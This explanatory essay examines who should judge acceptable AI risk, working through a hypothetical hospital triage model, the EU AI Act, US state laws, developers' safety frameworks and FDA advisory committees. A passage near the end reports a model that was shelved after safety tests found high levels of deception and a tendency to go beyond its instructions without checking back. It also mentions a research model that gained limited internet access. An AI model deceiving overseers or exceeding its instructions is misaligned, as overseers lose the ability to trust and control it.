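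A vote works only if the losers accept the result, and it matters who takes part. Developers that considered a model too dangerous to build have none to release, so a vote among those able to release one leaves out some of the strongest opponents. Bostrom and colleagues accept that there may also be moral reasons to include everyone affected. They suggest that actors who can't hold a vote should each imagine one and go along with the likely result, though an optimist may wrongly assume that the others agree.

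Critics reply that lone dissenters have often been right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. They suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone more easily than the failures, and that the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. They add that the curse can be real even if acting alone has been good on balance, because institutions may have discouraged it too much. An AI company's employee who reveals a hidden danger also acts alone, but a rule against publishing dangerous models needn't prevent such disclosures.

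### Dividing the decision

The four groups could each make the part of the decision that suits them best. People with accurate records and relevant information would estimate the probabilities, the people exposed would judge how bad each harm is, and a public body would set the limit on acceptable risk. The developer's financial interest would then have less influence over the limit, and patients' dread would affect the weight given to a harm but not its estimated probability.

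Suppose the best judges put the risk of a serious injury from the triage model at 4% a year. If patients consider the injury ten times as bad as the model's yearly benefits are good, the expected harm equals the benefit at a risk of 10%, so the model is worth having. If they consider the injury 40 times as bad, the break-even risk is 2.5%, so the model is not worth having.

In this example, the patients have already set the limit. If the only aim is the best average result, the public body has nothing left to decide. It has a separate role only if it considers something else, such as whether one group bears too much of the risk, whether a rare disaster deserves extra caution, or whether similar hospitals should follow the same standard.

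The division also leaves room for manipulation. A patient who opposes the model could call the injury 100 times as bad as the benefit is good and bring the limit down to 1%, just as a developer can understate the probability. The public body could check patients' answers against the risks they accept in other treatments. It should also ask the patients who would benefit from shorter waits, since they are affected too. All the parties have to agree first on which injuries count, so that the judges and the patients consider the same ones.

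Impossibility results show that combining people's beliefs and values separately can lead to a decision that conflicts with what everyone wants, even when the two are separated honestly. The parties should therefore still discuss the evidence first.

### Do estimates of probability depend on values?

The proposal assumes that experts can estimate a risk without making value judgments. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

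Suppose a hospital tests the triage model on 1,000 arrivals. An acceptable model would rank about ten of them dangerously low, and an unacceptable one about 20. If the analysts reject the model at 15 or more dangerous rankings, they will reject an acceptable model about 8% of the time and accept an unacceptable one about 10% of the time. If they raise the cut-off to 18, they will reject an acceptable model only about 1% of the time, but accept an unacceptable one about 30% of the time. The choice of cut-off depends on whether needless rejections are worse than injuries, which is not a statistical question.

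Some philosophers reply that scientists needn't accept or reject anything. The analysts could report that they found 16 dangerous rankings, a result about three times as likely from the unacceptable model as from the acceptable one, and let the board decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This seems less serious than accepting that the model is safe, because the analysts can also report how uncertain their figure is, but they still have to stop checking at some point. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers can't in practice avoid value judgments, partly because of the format in which they have to communicate their results. For instance, an analyst who thinks the risk is 3.6% may have to call it "low" or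 "moderate" on the board's form.

Values can also influence a risk assessment before anyone calculates a probability. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Heather Douglas (2000) uses studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, to argue that scientists should consider the consequences of error within their research as well as when they report it. Her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), challenges the idea that experts can first measure a risk neutrally and leave others to negotiate what to do about it. She finds problems of interpretation in studies of exposed people, animals and biochemical processes. For example, when the data can't show whether a small dose is harmless, assuming that there is a safe dose may endanger the public, while assuming that there is none may burden industry needlessly.

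Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend the traditional view. They argue that the fact that science can be wrong doesn't show that it needs social values. They also argue that a statistical cut-off helps scientists decide whether there is a real effect in their data, not whether to accept a theory. Letting social values influence the evidence could encourage wishful thinking, and people may find it harder to agree about values than about facts.

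The hospital can use the division of labour without settling this dispute. Its analysts could calculate the risk under each reasonable assumption and show the board the results. If the risk is 3% when they count only permanent injuries and 7% when they also count temporary ones, patients should help choose the definition, because the board's 6% limit lies between the two. If both figures are below the limit, the choice of definition doesn't affect the decision.

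The analysts should not, however, raise their estimate out of caution without telling the board. If they report 8% instead of 4%, and the board has already set a strict limit for the same reason, the caution is counted twice and the board may reject a model that meets its limit.

### Stakes and reversibility

Few hospitals could follow this process for every piece of software. According to Douglas and colleagues, the Australian government has proposed sorting AI uses into low, medium and high risk by how large, long-lasting and reversible their effects are. The same factors could help determine who decides. The table gives one possible arrangement.

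| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Appointment reminders: the hospital decides, tells patients and responds to complaints | Publishing the weights of a small translation model: the developer decides after an outside check |
| High stakes | The triage model: the hospital runs a trial within public limits, and patients' representatives can demand a review | Publishing the weights of a model that could help design viruses: a public authority decides, with other countries where possible |

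When the stakes are low and a hospital makes many similar decisions, it can reasonably choose whatever does the most good on average because, as Hansson explains, good and bad luck tend to even out over many cases. If compulsory seat belts reduce a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die. This reasoning doesn't work for a single catastrophe, because no later successes could make up for it. *Gain-of-Function Research*, on experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, favours Hansson's rule about fair exposure over maximising the expected benefit.

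If the hospital can easily switch a system off, it can start with a short trial. If the yearly risk of injury is 5%, a one-month trial carries a risk of only about 0.4%. A month is probably too short to observe an injury, but the hospital could count dangerous scores and how often nurses correct them. Switching the system off can't undo an injury, however, and the hospital may not notice a problem in time. The model will also become harder to withdraw if the hospital lets its experienced triage nurses go.

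Actors can agree to wait before taking an irreversible step. Bostrom and colleagues describe how, in 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. This gave scientists time to discuss the danger before any one of them could decide for everyone.

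Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a triage model would prevent two deaths a year, and a hospital delays it for a year to rule out a small risk, two patients die who would have lived. Whoever decides should therefore estimate the harm from refusing a system as carefully as the harm from deploying it.

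## Who decides today, and whose judgments must be heard?

As of December 2026, the developer usually decides whether to release an AI system, and the deployer decides whether to use it. Laws in the EU and several US states require them to assess risks and report some of the results, but seldom require them to get anyone else's approval first. Affected people have more rights to information about a system than to a say in whether it is used.

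### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems would cover the triage model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Those rules don't apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The change came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

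The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the new dates. The rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Triage software may also count as a medical device, so both dates could matter to the hospital.

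Once the rules apply, the provider will make the first judgment. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, it must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and test the system against thresholds chosen in advance. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't set an acceptable level or specify who judges it, but the provider runs the process and so makes that judgment. It must consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups, but it doesn't have to ask them.

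*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable and supported amendments that would add considerations of reasonableness, costs and benefits, along with more stakeholder involvement and guidance from regulators. The article as adopted still leaves the provider to work out what "acceptable" means. The triage model's developer could in good faith accept a 1% risk of serious injury without knowing that patients would accept no more than 1%, or that the hospital estimates the risk at 5%.

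For most Annex III systems, the provider also checks its own compliance. But many medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that assesses products under EU law and must be independent of the provider and its competitors. The body can keep a device off the market by refusing the certificate. It judges whether the device meets the legal requirements, not whether one hospital's patients find the risk worthwhile.

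The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital, as a deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. The hospital can therefore stop using a system on its own judgment, even if the provider considers it acceptable.

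Before first use, a public hospital, or a private one that provides public services, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The same duty falls on organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment describes:

- how, when and how often the deployer will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer
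- how people will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

The hospital must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The article does not require the hospital to wait for a reply. The authority can later order a dangerous system off the market, but by then the system may already have harmed patients.

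The European Commission's *Recital 96* says that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in the assessment. A recital explains a law but creates no duty of its own. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring deployers, except small companies, to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. The final law left out this requirement.

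The 2026 amendments let deployers reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could narrow the AI Act assessment to data protection. For the triage model, it might cover who can see a patient's score but miss what happens to patients who can't describe their pain in the local language. However, the privacy assessment carries a stronger duty to consult people than the AI Act contains. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation must, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it uses, though it can argue that asking patients isn't appropriate.

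The AI Act gives affected people other rights. The hospital must tell patients that a high-risk system is helping make decisions about them. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator, describes a further right to a clear explanation of the system's role when a decision significantly harms someone's health, safety or rights. A patient could use this right to find out why she waited three hours, but only after the model was in use.

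Nurses may have more power than patients. Article 26 only requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the Act also lets countries protect workers further. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect, generally has to agree before a company introduces technology that can monitor staff. If the council and the company can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This rule might well cover a triage model that recorded how often each nurse overruled it, so the nurses' representatives could delay its introduction.

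The Act requires outside permission for one use of AI. Police who use it to search recorded images for a convicted person or a suspect must get authorisation from a court or an independent authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need authorisation when they are first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data. The Act has no similar procedure for hospitals.

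### The code for general-purpose models

The most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

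Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable "systemic" risk, such as the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It compares the model with these criteria, leaving a margin for error, and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer therefore both estimates the risk and sets the limit.

The code requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators examine its model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluators. The evaluators report what they find, and the company decides what to do about it. The company must also describe whether, and how, input from governments or other outsiders affects its decisions to proceed, but it can comply by saying that such input has no effect.

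The Commission has more power than the evaluators. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This lets a public authority overrule a developer's judgment, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### Three US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law gives the public more information about the developer's judgment but doesn't replace that judgment with anyone else's.

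New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed this ban.

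Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had broken its own rules, and the prospect of an audit may deter it from breaking them. But a developer can release several models in a year, so an annual audit may come too late to affect a particular release.

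None of the three laws requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before a release, and all three are designed for catastrophes. California's law, for example, concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A triage model that contributed to one serious injury a year would be far below that level, and its developer would probably be too small for the law to cover.

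### Sign-off inside the companies

Outsiders rarely have a veto, so it matters a great deal who inside the company can block a release. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. The trust gives people who don't profit from a release some influence over those who approve it, though it doesn't vote on each model.

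The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The company can release the model only after an internal governance body finds the argument adequate.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision and halt a release. This separates the people who assess the risk from those who decide, as the hospital board might, but all of them work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

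In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, for regulators, intended to match California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. A model could therefore be acceptable under the legal framework and still fail OpenAI's own test, but OpenAI can change that test whenever it likes.

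Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because its Astra model was close to a critical level of hacking ability. New monitoring raised computing costs by about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made this finding itself, and the finding required it to add stronger safeguards before release.

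Later that month, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) adds that the company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, to do more complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

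The decision is good evidence that a developer's safety staff can stop a product the company wants to sell. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results. If its leaders had decided the deception was tolerable, none of the three state laws would have required anyone else to agree.

Some dangers arise before there is a product to release. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

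OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the stricter process that followed. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company says the new requirements are slowing its releases. The first review is useful because staff may rely on a model for months before the public sees it, but the reviewers still work for the developer.

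Outside reviewers can correct a company's account without changing its decision. For example, METR found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, but the finding came three months after Anthropic published its report.

### Whether dissent reaches the people who decide

Internal sign-off works only if those who approve a release hear from staff who think it unsafe. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

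The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Companies have good reasons to protect confidential information, since a leak could expose customers or help a competitor, but they can also use confidentiality rules to punish critics. Even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, employees who believe otherwise may become more careful about what they say.

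If some assessors keep quiet, the pooled estimate can change as much as it would under a different formula. Suppose ten engineers assess a model, and seven put the risk at 2% and three at 20%. Their average is 7.4%, above a 6% limit. If the three more worried engineers keep quiet, the average is 2%, and readers of the report can't tell that any estimates are missing.

California's SB 53 addresses part of this problem. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. The law also protects staff responsible for managing critical risks if they take certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so a researcher who discloses too much to one, such as METR, can't count on the same protection.

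About 1,100 employees publicly disagreed with current practice by signing the open letter on pacing AI development, but a company can't assume they would also object to a particular release in front of the executive who wants it. The company could ask reviewers for private written estimates of the risk before any meeting, as the IDEA protocol does, and give the board every estimate instead of an average.

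### A government veto

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to overrule companies like his. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing for the leading developers, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

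The plan would go further than the EU code, because the government could act on the evaluators' findings before a dangerous model existed. Evaluators who worked inside the company would also depend less on the summary it chose to give them. But the plan would add only the judgments of technical experts and officials. The people a system affects would have no separate role and would have to rely on the government to speak for them.

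Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", or regulation that an industry shapes to serve itself. The objection is plausible, because a rich company can afford tests and delays that might ruin a smaller rival, and a block on training could protect whoever is ahead. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and Amodei's motives don't affect whether outside tests would find dangers that developers had missed. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers and giving the companies no say in choosing evaluators.

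### Advisers who can't overrule the regulator

The US drug regulator, the FDA, has long combined outside advice with a veto over new drugs. A company can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it, and the advisory committees that vote on some drugs meet in public.

US law requires a drug committee to include specialists in the disease, a representative of consumers and a representative of the drug industry. The consumer representative can vote, but the industry representative can't, and can't come from a company that the decision directly affects. The FDA often adds a patient or carer, who can usually vote. Each meeting also includes at least an hour for the public to speak, so patients who aren't members can describe living with the disease or a drug's side effects.

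The US Food and Drug Administration doesn't have to follow its advisory committees. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*, found that the agency disagreed with 22% of committee recommendations. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than the committee.

The FDA can also be more lenient than its advisers. In November 2020 an advisory committee considered the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another. Asked whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned. Because the committee had voted in public, anyone could see that the agency had rejected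 its advice and demand an explanation.

The hospital board could borrow much of this design. A panel of emergency doctors, nurses, statisticians and patients would question the developer in public and vote on specific questions, such as whether the trial included enough night shifts. The developer would have a seat but no vote. The board would still make the decision, and would publish its reasons if it disagreed with the panel.

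One or two patients on a committee of a dozen will rarely change the result of a vote, so they have to persuade the others. The hospital would also need to check members for financial ties, which were associated with favourable votes on the FDA's committees.

The table compares these arrangements with the EU, state and company rules. "Block" means the power to stop a release or use, even after it has begun.

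| Regime | Who judges the risk | Who must be consulted | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (Annex III from December 2027) | Provider, then deployer | Affected people: no general duty. Workers and people subject to decisions must be informed | Provider; deployer for its own use; notified body for some products; authorities, usually after release |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Developer | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Developer; European Commission |
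| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Nobody | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developer | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Developer |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust are informed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI's framework | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership; the board's safety committee |
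| Google DeepMind's framework | Internal governance body | Nobody outside the company | Internal governance body |
| Amodei's proposal | Developer, outside testers and government | Outside testers | Developer; government, for risky training |
| US drug approval | FDA | No committee for most drugs; any drug committee must include a consumer representative | FDA |
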